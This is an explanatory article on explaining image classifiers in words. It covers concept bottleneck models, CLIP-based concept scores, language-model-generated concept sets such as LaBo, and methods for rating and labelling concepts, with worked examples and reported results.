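# Explaining image classifiers in words: concept, attribute and caption bottlenecks

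## Image classifiers, concepts and the idea of a bottleneck

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples and store it in millions of numerical weights. A user cannot tell from reading these weights why the classifier gave a particular answer.

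Researchers have tried to give such reasons in ordinary language. A concept bottleneck model makes the decision pass through a list of named properties, such as "yellow belly". A caption bottleneck makes it pass through a written description of the picture. Other methods leave a finished classifier unchanged and translate its internal numbers into words. Most of this work is recent. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images.

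### What a classifier computes

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The larger part of the network, the backbone, turns this grid into a feature vector, a list that typically has between several hundred and a few thousand entries. The head, which is the last layer and usually a linear one, turns the feature vector into one score per class. If the feature vector has the entries z₁ to zₙ, a linear head computes the score of a class as

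w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

where the weights w and the constant b are numbers that training has set separately for each class. The class with the highest score is the answer. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, an operation with the name softmax.

Everything in this formula is easy to read except z. Anyone can see that feature 731 has a large positive weight for "goldfinch", but the feature has no name. Training pushed it towards whatever values reduced the errors. It may respond to yellow, to a small beak against leaves, or to a mixture that English has no word for.

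### What heat maps leave out

The usual explanation of an image classifier's answer is a heat map, which colours the pixels that mattered most. Some methods find these pixels by computing a gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. Others alter parts of the picture and record how the score changes.

In an example from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a standard network classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The heat map marked a region of the picture but did not explain the mistake. The paper's own method groups recurring patterns in the network's internal numbers and displays image crops for each group. It pointed to dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and to ski trousers, which people wear when they clear snow. In the paper's words, heat maps show "where the model looks but not what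 it sees".

The gap is widest where classes differ only in detail. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, examined a network that had correctly recognised a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heat map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether colour or shape had mattered, or how much the head had contributed compared with the feathers. Heat maps for other birds almost always highlighted the head or upper body, so two species can get nearly the same map for different reasons.

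They also tested what people can learn from the maps. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. Heat maps ought to suit this question, because a border has a location. With maps from Integrated Gradients, a well-known gradient method, participants spotted the influence in 53.7% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 49.7% of the others, where guessing would give 50% for each. Yet they reported more confidence with these maps than with any other method, about 77%. Grad-CAM, the best of the ordinary heat-map methods in the study, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. Explanations that split the map by concept and illustrated each concept with example images reached 89.1% and 72.6%, though participants found them the least clear.

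Some heat-map methods have a more basic fault. They produce similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random weights, according to a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues cited in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025).

### The concept bottleneck model

In this literature, a concept is a property with a name in words. An attribute is a concept that describes how a thing looks, such as "hooked beak". Researchers began using attributes in image recognition before deep networks dominated the field. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used them to compare faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals, including kinds for which their system had no training pictures. Networks that went straight from pixels to classes soon became more accurate than these systems, and interest in attributes declined.

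Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took it up again with a recipe that changes little in an ordinary network. They resize one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept. During training they penalise each unit for departing from the label that people gave for its concept. The output of the unit is the concept score, a number for how strongly the concept is present in the image. The head then computes the class from the concept scores alone. In symbols, the prediction is f(g(x)): g turns the image x into k concept scores, and f turns those scores into a class. No other route leads from the image to the answer, hence "bottleneck". When f is linear, as it was in their bird experiments, the score of a class is

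w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ + b

which is the formula of the ordinary head with named concepts c in place of nameless features z.

For their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The crowd workers who had labelled the attributes were not birders and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. Because of the vote, a photograph can have a label for a belly that is hidden behind a branch.

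A standard network misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs. The bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% when the researchers trained g and f jointly, and about 24% when they trained g on the concept labels alone. Joint training improves accuracy by letting the concept scores shift towards whatever helps the classification, but the scores may then match their names less well. On the researchers' other task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical signs, the bottleneck did not increase the error. On a scale from 0 to 3, the root mean square error was 0.418 for the joint model and 0.441 for the standard network.

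The bottleneck reduced errors in one artificial test. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, while the joint bottleneck model's was 48.2%. They suggest that because several species share each attribute, the training images show "yellow belly" against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. They do not expect the same benefit from every concept set or under every change of scene.

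Later work has not removed the difficulties. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still counts an accuracy gap with opaque models among the fundamental limitations. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can do well on both classes and concepts while its concept scores depend on the wrong part of the image or leak class information that the named concepts do not carry.

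### A worked example

In this example, the bottleneck has three concepts and two classes, and the constant b is zero. For one photograph, g returns 0.9 for "yellow belly", 0.2 for "black crown" and 0.1 for "hooked beak". Each product in the table is a concept score times a class weight.

| Concept | Score | Weight for goldfinch | Product | Weight for crow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −2 | −1.8 |
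| black crown | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| hooked beak | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Class score** | | | **1.9** | | **−1.5** |

The model predicts "goldfinch" with a softmax probability of about 97%. The products explain this prediction by showing that nearly all of the goldfinch score comes from the yellow belly, which also accounts for the crow's low score.

In the table, a concept favours one class over another by the difference between its products for the two classes. For goldfinch and crow, this difference is 3.6 for the yellow belly, 0 for the black crown and −0.2 for the hooked beak. "Black crown" adds 0.2 to both classes, so it is not a reason to choose goldfinch over crow.

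Now suppose that a user sets the score for "yellow belly" to 0 by hand. The class scores become 0.1 for goldfinch and 0.3 for crow, so the prediction changes to "crow". This kind of change is called an intervention, and it shows that the model would have predicted "crow" without the yellow belly. The weights also determine where the prediction changes. If the other two concept scores stay the same, it changes when the score for "yellow belly" falls below 0.05.

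Interventions can also correct mistakes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concept scores for each knee X-ray with the radiologists' readings, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They stress that an intervention changes a number inside the model and does not show what causes what in the world. For example, correcting the score for swelling can improve the predicted grade even if swelling only accompanies arthritis and does not cause it.

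The table starts from the concept scores, so it cannot explain them. Explaining why this belly got 0.9 would require explaining g, which is still a deep network.

### CLIP and the shared space of images and text

The original method needs people to label every concept in the training data, which is expensive. Many later methods get their concept scores from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together, and often get their list of concepts from a language model. The most common vision-language model is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

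CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both end in vectors of the same length, so that a picture and a phrase become two points in one space. The measure of how well they match is cosine similarity, which for vectors p and q is

(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ) / (|p| · |q|)

where |p| is the length of p. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 · 5) = 0.96.

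CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every text in the batch, about a billion combinations, and adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones. The trained model can classify images without further training. The user encodes "A photo of a goldfinch." and a similar line for every other class, and the line closest to the image gives the predicted class. Radford and colleagues describe the image encoder as the backbone and the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

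Replacing the class name with "yellow belly" turns the similarity into a rough score for that concept, with no human label needed. The score depends on the wording, however. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, but the text encoder receives the same input for both if the text is only "crane".

Two other kinds of model supply the words. A language model predicts which piece of text is likely to follow a given text, and it writes by adding one piece at a time. A captioning model takes an image and writes a description of it.

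### Building a classifier that explains itself, or explaining one that exists

People who ask for an explanation in words may want a new classifier that bases its decisions on words, or they may want to know why an existing classifier gives the answers it does. The literature does not always distinguish between these goals.

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from concept scores, so changing those scores can change the answer. A post-hoc explanation describes an existing classifier but plays no part in its computation, so removing the explanation leaves the classifier's behavior unchanged. This kind of explanation doesn't reduce accuracy or constrain the model. However, *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) notes that nothing guarantees it matches the model's actual reasoning.

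Koh and colleagues measured part of the difference by training a linear probe, a small extra classifier, to recover each concept from the features of their standard bird network, which had never received concept labels. The probes got 9% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, relay the objection that even a successful probe may pick up only a correlation, since the network may not use the information the probe finds.

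The term "post-hoc concept bottleneck model" can cause confusion here. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that keeps a pretrained backbone frozen, with its weights unchanged, and adds a newly trained concept layer and head. Because the new head replaces the old one, the result is a second classifier, which explains its own answers and may disagree with the original on any given picture. Its explanations therefore cannot simply be used to find out why the original classifier called an astronaut a shovel.

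### Scored concepts, phrases and sentences

Explanations use text of different lengths, and the length affects what a reader can do with it. Scored concepts, like those in the goldfinch table, are short names with numbers whose sum the reader can check.

A concept can also be a longer phrase, such as "brown head with white stripes", which Yang and colleagues got for sparrows from GPT-3, a language model by OpenAI. Their system scores each phrase with CLIP and weights the scores in a linear head, so the arithmetic in the table still applies. But this phrase combines two properties in one score, so we can't tell from a low score whether the brown head or the stripes were missing.

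A sentence such as "a small yellow bird hangs upside down from a thistle" can express relations between things that a list of separate scores loses, but its words come without weights. In a caption bottleneck, a text classifier reads the sentence and returns the class, so finding out how much "yellow" counted compared with "thistle" requires examining that classifier. Sentences can also serve post-hoc explanation. Lee and colleagues describe MILAN, a method that writes a short description for a single unit of a network that someone else has already trained.

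## The concept set: who chooses the words

A concept bottleneck model's explanations can use only concepts from a list called the concept set. In most systems, this list is fixed before training starts. If "forked tail" is not on the list, it cannot appear in an explanation, even for a bird that people recognise by its tail.

### What a good concept set needs

The concepts should be visible in the image, since the concept scores come from the image. Together they should be enough to tell the classes apart. They should be short enough to read and should not contain class names, because a concept like "looks like a goldfinch" makes the class easy to predict without explaining the prediction.

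A program can check the last two demands. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) discards any candidate that contains a class name, and any whose CLIP text vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of an earlier concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits concepts to 30 characters and removes near-synonyms. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a language model wrote about 26 concepts per class, and 17 remained after these filters.

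Testing for sufficiency requires a trained model. *ReCBM* (2026) sets every concept outside a candidate subset to "unknown", with a probability of 0.5 and maximum uncertainty. The subset counts as sufficient only if the model keeps the same chosen share of both its class accuracy and its concept accuracy. Visibility is harder to test automatically, and researchers often ask people to judge it.

Nobody knows the right number of concepts. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) put a reasonable number between log₂ n, where n is the number of classes, and the length of the text vectors. For 200 bird species the lower limit is 8, since eight yes-or-no concepts allow 256 combinations. Eight concepts would be enough only if every species had its own combination and the model got all eight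 right. One published system uses 32 concepts for these 200 species, and another uses 10,000.

### Lists written by experts

People wrote the lists of bird attributes and clinical signs used in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Experts can name distinctions already used in their field and tailor the list to its purpose. Tapli and colleagues give the example of a haematologist who defines the shapes that matter for classifying blood cells.

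Writing such a list takes a lot of work, and the writer may leave out something important. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, discuss predicting which patients will return to hospital. "Smoking status" is an obvious concept, but so are the narrower "has quit smoking" and the broader "substance use", and there are endless other variations. If the list lacks an important concept, the model may mislead its users about which concepts matter.

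An expert's words may also suit people better than they suit the model that scores them. Yang and colleagues compared their system with CompDL, which feeds human-written class descriptions to CLIP. With the same CLIP backbone, CompDL reached 52.6% accuracy on the 200 bird species and their system reached 71.8%. The systems differ in more than their word lists, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of the words alone.

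### LaBo: a language model writes the list

Later papers still compare their methods with LaBo, the system of Yang and colleagues. For each class, GPT-3 completes prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like" until there are 500 sentences. A second language model, T5, cuts the sentences into shorter phrases, and a string search deletes the class names. Ambiguous names need special prompts. For the flower "bird of paradise", GPT-3 at first wrote about birds.

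LaBo then keeps 50 phrases per class by default. It rates a possible selection C for a class with the formula

F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c)

where α and β set the balance between the two parts. The first sum runs over the selected phrases c and rewards phrases that discriminate between classes. To get D(c), LaBo averages the CLIP similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class, then divides the averages by their total. This gives shares p₁ to p_N, one per class, and D(c) is the sum of p · ln p. With three classes, a phrase with the shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets −0.64, while a phrase that fits all three equally gets −1.10 and so loses.

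The second sum rewards variety. It adds up how similar each candidate phrase s for the class is to the nearest selected phrase. Once "black wings" is in the selection, adding "wings that are black" hardly raises the sum. Because of these diminishing returns, LaBo can build the selection greedily, adding the best remaining phrase at each step.

A softmax makes all weights in LaBo's linear head positive, so no concept can count against a class the way "hooked beak" counted against the goldfinch in the worked example. When training images are scarce, a concept's weight for a class also starts higher if GPT-3 wrote that concept for the class.

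This knowledge from text helps most when there are few training images. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy across 11 image collections, compared with 51.7% for an ordinary linear head on CLIP features. With all training images, the linear head was more accurate, averaging 87.4% compared with 85.7% for LaBo.

The choice of phrases mattered less as the data grew. Selecting from GPT-3's phrases with the formula rather than at random raised accuracy by almost four percentage points with one image per class, but by only 0.7 with all images. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the list contains the right words, and some models do equally well with random words.

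Yang and colleagues also asked crowd workers about the five highest-weighted phrases of sampled classes. For each phrase, the workers marked which of ten pictures of the class it described, and which of the ten pictures that CLIP had ranked highest for it. On average they marked 24.0% of the class pictures and 14.1% of the CLIP-ranked pictures. Both figures are low for phrases that serve as explanations, though this is partly because CIFAR pictures are blurry. With randomly selected phrases, the workers marked 22.5% of the CLIP-ranked pictures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the formula favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images.

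GPT-3 can name things that people have often written about. On ImageNet, its phrases did better with the crowd workers than phrases from Wikipedia or the dictionary WordNet. GPT-3 has little to draw on for rare species or differences that nobody has described.

### Search guided by results

In LaBo the language model never receives any information about how well its phrases worked. Several later methods close this loop.

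*Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) starts with random attributes and does not give the language model, Llama 2, the class names. The program keeps a bank of attribute lists. In each round it draws several lists for a class, sorts them by how well they classified the training images, and passes them to Llama 2, which writes a similar new list. CLIP scores the new attributes on the images, and the score of a class is the average over its attributes. The program adds the best new version to the bank and repeats the process. A preliminary stage separates each class from unrelated ones, so that the list includes general features of the class before the program searches for fine differences.

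They tested the method on five families of plants, animals and fungi, with five or six species each. The evolved lists averaged 50% accuracy, about 18 percentage points above the best alternative for each family, even though most of the alternatives used the species names. The attributes for lichens describe structure and hardly mention colour, which the species share. The tests were probably small, since every score for the five-species families is an even number, as it would be with 50 test pictures.

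They also used computer-generated pictures of imaginary things, made from meaningless words. A language model has no facts about these things to draw on, but the search still found usable attributes. On one collection it reached 79.2%, against 38.7% for the best alternative. The method can therefore describe a class that has no name, as long as ordinary words for shape, colour and texture are enough to tell it apart.

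Feng and colleagues treat the search as a problem of statistics. Their concepts are questions such as "Does the patient currently have diabetes?", and a model typically uses only about five of them. The program repeatedly removes one concept and asks a language model for replacements, showing it information from part of the data, for instance half. The rest of the data decides whether the replacement stays. In the simplest version, the probability of accepting it is

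min(1, P(held-out labels | new set) / P(held-out labels | old set))

where both probabilities also take the first part of the labels into account. A replacement that makes the held-out labels more probable always gets in, and one that makes them half as probable gets in half of the time. The split is there for a reason. Without any data, the language model would propose many irrelevant concepts. With all of the data, no evidence would be left to overrule a bad proposal.

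Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the search settles on the concepts that predict the label most accurately, even if the language model's prior is poor. These concepts need not be causes of the label. The search also produces many plausible concept sets instead of one, so a user can see which concepts recur and which are interchangeable.

Jiang and colleagues' agent also adjusts the number of concepts. It prompts GPT-4o for visual features that distinguish each class from similar ones, trains a small model on 16 images per class, and records which concepts support which classes. It then removes any concept that supports no class. If two concepts support exactly the same classes to nearly the same degree, it removes the weaker one. A class needs new concepts if it has none or shares all of them with another class, and the agent repeats the process until no class needs new ones.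 On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it stopped after four rounds with nine concepts. During those rounds it singled out pairs that people also find similar, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck.

With about one concept per class, this system was on average 6 percentage points more accurate than LaBo with the same number of concepts. But part of the gain may come from how it scores concepts. Although the concept list contains no class names, the text that CLIP receives for each score includes the class name next to the concept, so the score can reflect how much the picture looks like a cardinal as well as how red its feathers are.

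The measure of interpretability needs similar care. On CIFAR-100, the feedback rounds raised it from 67.9% to 79.3%. Removing a table in which GPT-4o had marked false pairs of concept and class lowered it to 39.6% but raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.0%. GPT-4-turbo answered the test questions, so the measure was largely a test of one OpenAI model's fact-checking using another's answers. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts a prediction as a success only if the class is right and the concepts behind it pass three quality criteria.

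### Discovery inside a network

All of these methods start with words and then check whether an image model can detect them. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for recurring patterns in CLIP's image features first and names them afterwards.

Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its own input. It turns a CLIP feature vector a into a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

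â = h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + … + hₘpₘ

Training reduces the squared distance between â and a, plus a penalty on the size of the numbers in h. Because of the penalty, only a few units are active for any one image, and each unit tends to stand for one recurring pattern. Each unit's vector p lies in CLIP's shared space for images and text, so Rao and colleagues compare it with the vectors of the 20,000 most frequent English words and name the unit after the word with the highest cosine similarity. For a picture of a ball pit, the most active units were named "colorful", "spheres" and "fence".

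The method discovers and names units without using the classes of the later task, so the same units can serve many classifiers. Some units are surprisingly general, such as "asleep", which responds to sleeping animals of different species. But every unit gets the nearest word, even if that word is far away. In a study with human raters, units that matched their word poorly were less likely to show a consistent pattern. The method cannot give a good name to anything that needs more than one word, and it works only on networks that share a space with text.

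Two other methods keep CLIP but choose from existing phrases. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) works without labels, selecting one at a time the phrases whose text vectors best rebuild the image features. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines common adjectives and nouns into short phrases and keeps those that often match pictures in a large unlabelled collection. Other researchers mine concepts from captions or add learned concepts to a fixed list.

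De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extend discovery to image classifiers that have no connection to text. They train a sparse autoencoder on the features of an ordinary classifier. For each unit, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not, half of which look similar to the first ten. GPT-4.1 then writes a short description of the unit without using class names.

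De Santis and colleagues treat this description as a hypothesis about the unit. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, and a new concept layer trained on these labels provides the concept score, rather than the unit itself. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

To compare methods with equally short explanations, they adjusted each model until an average of five concepts made up at least 95% of the contributions to a class score. On the bird photographs, their model reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the original classifier. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 69.1%, and Discover-then-Name reached 48.1% with the better of two CLIP backbones. Discover-then-Name's low score may be due as much to CLIP's features as to its vocabulary, because the non-CLIP backbone in the comparison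 was specialized for these birds.

This kind of list can contain distinctions that no expert wrote down, if GPT-4.1 detects them in the examples. It can also contain misunderstandings. Some descriptions of moles refer to skin tone, probably because the highlighting drew attention to the surrounding skin.

### Phrases that name nothing visible

Language models often list properties that can't be seen in an image. De Santis and colleagues cite "loud" and "spicy" as examples from earlier concept sets, and found "warm to the touch" in a list for skin lesions. CLIP scores these phrases just as it scores "yellow belly", so the score doesn't show whether a phrase describes something visible. A high score for "loud" presumably comes from something that often accompanies noise, such as a stage or a loudspeaker, so the explanation names the wrong feature even if the prediction is correct.

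Encyclopaedic facts cause the same problem. One of LaBo's three highest-weighted concepts for the Arctic tern is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. One of the three for the tiger lily is a scientific name, which is a class name in Latin that the string search missed. For the Barberton daisy, LaBo used the scientific name of the dandelion. A false fact can still carry a large weight, because training rewards only how useful its score is.

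A phrase can also mix what is visible with what is not. LaBo's top concept for the badger combines two visible features, short legs and a long body, with the inference that they make it an excellent digger. The whole phrase gets one score, as does the sparrow's "brown head with white stripes".

He and colleagues avoid these phrases by using images to filter common words. With all training data, their model averaged 85.6% over the test collections and LaBo averaged 85.2%, but LaBo was 5 points better with one image per class. Words for visible things are not always good reasons for a classification. The top three concepts for the polar bear were "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal", although an enclosure is part of the setting in zoo photographs and not a property of the bear.

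The vocabulary also has to fit the subject. When He and colleagues removed all food words from a food classifier's list, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 86.3% with plenty of training images, and from 58.6% to 29.7% with one image per class. Since the classifier could still reach 86.3% without any food words, this again shows that we can learn little about the words from accuracy.

### Relations between objects

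A list of separate concepts cannot capture how objects relate to one another. "Fork", "plate" and "pancake" may all score highly for a picture, but the scores don't show which object is on which. A designer could add "pancake on a plate", but the number of such combinations grows too quickly to list them all.

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, replace the list with relations that a model writes for each picture. They use large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Given a picture and a question, the model writes up to five triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as (pancake, is on, plate), each with an importance between 0 and 1. Then the program removes the picture. The model predicts the next word of the answer from each triplet separately, and the program multiplies the predictions:

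P(word) ∝ P(word | r₁)^w₁ · P(word | r₂)^w₂ · … · P(word | rₖ)^wₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the triplets, and the weights w come from a softmax over the importances. Multiplication favours words that all the triplets support. However, the softmax leaves the weights close together. In the pancake example, the importances 0.95, 0.85 and 0.9 become 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33, and no triplet can weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another.

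On GQA, a set of questions about everyday pictures, the model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 55.0% correctly with triplets, 46.7% with a list of separate concepts and 60.7% with direct access to the picture. When Yamaguchi and Nishida swapped in randomly chosen triplets, accuracy fell to 12.4%, so the answers do depend on the triplets. On one test of college-level questions, however, another model did slightly worse with triplets than with separate concepts. Triplets can also fail on simple questions about what is visible.

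Because the model writes new triplets for every picture, there is no fixed list to inspect in advance. The answer can also appear in the explanation. In the pancake example, the question is which food is on the plate near the fork, and the triplets already contain the word "pancake". They show where the model located the pancake, but not why it identified the food as a pancake.

### Rating a concept set before training

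Because we can learn so little about the words from accuracy, Tapli and colleagues propose a measure that needs no trained classifier. It is based on the idea that in a good explanation, a few concepts should fit an image much better than the rest.

A vision-language model first computes the cosine similarity between an image and every concept. The next step subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both taken from the training data. A softmax then turns the 100 highest values into shares q₁ to q₁₀₀. The entropy of these shares is

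H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₁₀₀ ln q₁₀₀)

and the rating of the concept set is the average of H over all images. Lower is better, and the maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61. A second version averages the concept values over each class first, so that it rates how well the concepts fit whole classes.

With only three concepts, the values 3, 0 and 0 become the shares 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The first concept stands out, and the entropy is 0.37. The values 1, 1 and 1 become three equal shares, so no concept stands out and the entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three concepts.

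Tapli and colleagues compared relevant concepts with terms from Roman law. The relevant concepts came from GPT-3, except those for the birds, which were human-labelled attributes. The table gives the average entropy per image for two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP.

| Images | SAIL, relevant | SAIL, Roman law | CLIP, relevant | CLIP, Roman law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.479 | 4.480 |
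| CUB200 (birds) | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.456 | 4.422 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.482 | 4.472 |

With SAIL, the measure separates the lists clearly for objects and scenes, and less clearly for birds. It does not work with CLIP, where the two lists are rated equally for objects and the Roman law list gets the better rating for birds and scenes. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across models, which these figures do not support, though they warn that a concept set needs a separate rating for each vision-language model. That is a serious restriction, because most of the systems in this section get their scores from CLIP.

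By design, the measure also penalizes a list when many of its phrases fit the same image. A list of class names would probably score very well, since one name would stand out for each image. Shared attributes score worse because many of them fit the same bird, even when they are all accurate. Low entropy shows that a few phrases stand out for the vision-language model, but people still have to check that those phrases describe something in the picture.

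## The concept score: how a word is tied to an image

A concept score should measure how strongly a named property is present in an image. Two photographs of a goldfinch show how it can measure something else. A branch hides the bird's yellow belly in one, and someone has recoloured the belly blue in the other.

If the score for "yellow belly" measures whether the picture shows one, it should be low for both photographs. If it measures how strongly the phrase is associated with the species, it will be high for both, because goldfinches usually have yellow bellies. If it measures how similar the whole picture is to the phrase in a vector space, its value is hard to predict, because both pictures still show a small, mostly yellow bird.

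When the belly is hidden, the right score depends partly on how the concept is defined. A birdwatcher who recognises the goldfinch knows what colour its belly is, and the majority vote that Koh and colleagues used gives every photograph of a species the same label. But if a model infers the belly colour from the species, explaining the answer "goldfinch" by the belly colour is circular. When the belly is blue, a high score for "yellow belly" is wrong whatever the definition.

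### Fixed CLIP similarity

LaBo uses the simplest score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase. A new concept needs only a phrase, with no training, but CLIP has to process every image the classifier receives.

CLIP learned to match whole images with whole texts, and its training sets no threshold above which a property counts as present. A similarity of 0.25 for "yellow belly" therefore means little until we compare it with the values for other images or phrases. CLIP also represents the entire image as a single vector, so yellow wings or yellow flowers can raise the score for "yellow belly".

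### Label-free CBM: a projection fitted to CLIP's scores

In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues introduced Label-free CBM, which transfers CLIP's scores to other backbones. It keeps a backbone frozen and computes each concept score as a weighted sum of the backbone's features z:

gₖ(x) = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + … + wₖₙzₙ

Training chooses the weights so that the scores for concept k rise and fall across the training images in the same way as CLIP's similarities. Let q be the list of the projection's scores for all training images and p the list of CLIP's similarities for the same images. Training maximises

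sim(q, p) = cos(q̄³, p̄³)

where the bar means that each list has had its mean subtracted and has been divided by its standard deviation, and the cube applies to every entry. Cubing turns a standardised value of 2 into 8 and a value of 0.5 into 0.125, so a fourfold difference becomes a 64-fold one. As Schmalwasser and colleagues explain, this suppresses the noise from weak matches. Training concentrates on the images that stand out.

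The finished classifier no longer needs CLIP, and its backbone can be a specialised network. For the bird photographs, researchers usually choose one already trained to distinguish the same 200 species. This helps accuracy, but it also gives the projection many features that track the species. If CLIP tends to give goldfinches a high score for "yellow belly", the projection can reproduce that tendency by recognising goldfinches, without using the belly.

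### VLG-CBM: labels from an object detector

A similarity score does not show where in the image the property is. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore replaced it with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free text. Given an image and a phrase, Grounding DINO returns boxes around the places that match the phrase, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.

A language model first lists visual features for each class. For a training image of a goldfinch, the program then uses the detector to look for the features on the goldfinch list and keeps the boxes with a confidence above 0.15. The label oₖ is 1 if at least one box for concept k remains, and 0 otherwise. Concepts that never get a box are removed from the concept set.

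A linear layer on a frozen backbone learns to predict these labels. If sₖ is its predicted probability for concept k, training minimises the sum over all concepts and images of

−[oₖ ln sₖ + (1 − oₖ) ln(1 − sₖ)]

which is small when the probability is close to the label. Predicting 0.9 for a concept with the label 1 costs 0.11, and predicting 0.1 costs 2.30. Some training examples are crops of a single box, with only that box's concept as the label, which should tie the concept to its place in the picture. The effect on class accuracy was tiny. With crops in 20% of cases, accuracy on the birds was 75.83%, compared with 75.73% without crops, and it fell to 72.29% when every example was a crop.

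These labels depend partly on the image's class, although the boxes suggest that they describe the picture. The program searches only for features listed for that class. A crow with a yellow belly would get the label 0 for "yellow belly", because that feature isn't listed for crows and the program never searches for it. For a goldfinch with a hidden belly, the program does search for a yellow one, and the low threshold makes a false detection more likely. When Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with human labels for the birds, recall was 0.97 and precision was 0.72, so the detector missed very few of the attributes that were present, but more than a quarter of its "present" labels were wrong. They consider the effect of these false detections minimal, judging by the model's accuracy and its most strongly activated images.

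### How well models label concepts

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three automatic annotators with human labels. The comparison covered the 112 bird attributes, 39 properties of celebrity faces, such as "eyeglasses", and 42 properties of computer-generated 3D objects, such as "red wall". All annotators used the same human-written concept names, so differences in vocabulary did not affect the results.

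CLIP produces similarities rather than labels, so the researchers trained a small classifier for each concept on CLIP's image vectors. The third annotator, the vision-language model LLaVA, had to answer "Yes" or "No" for every concept. The table gives precision first and recall second.

| Annotator | 3D objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
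| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No annotator is reliable on all three collections. Results are worst on the 3D objects, whose colours and shapes people can identify easily. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures differ too much from the models' training data. They add that larger models might label better, at a higher cost.

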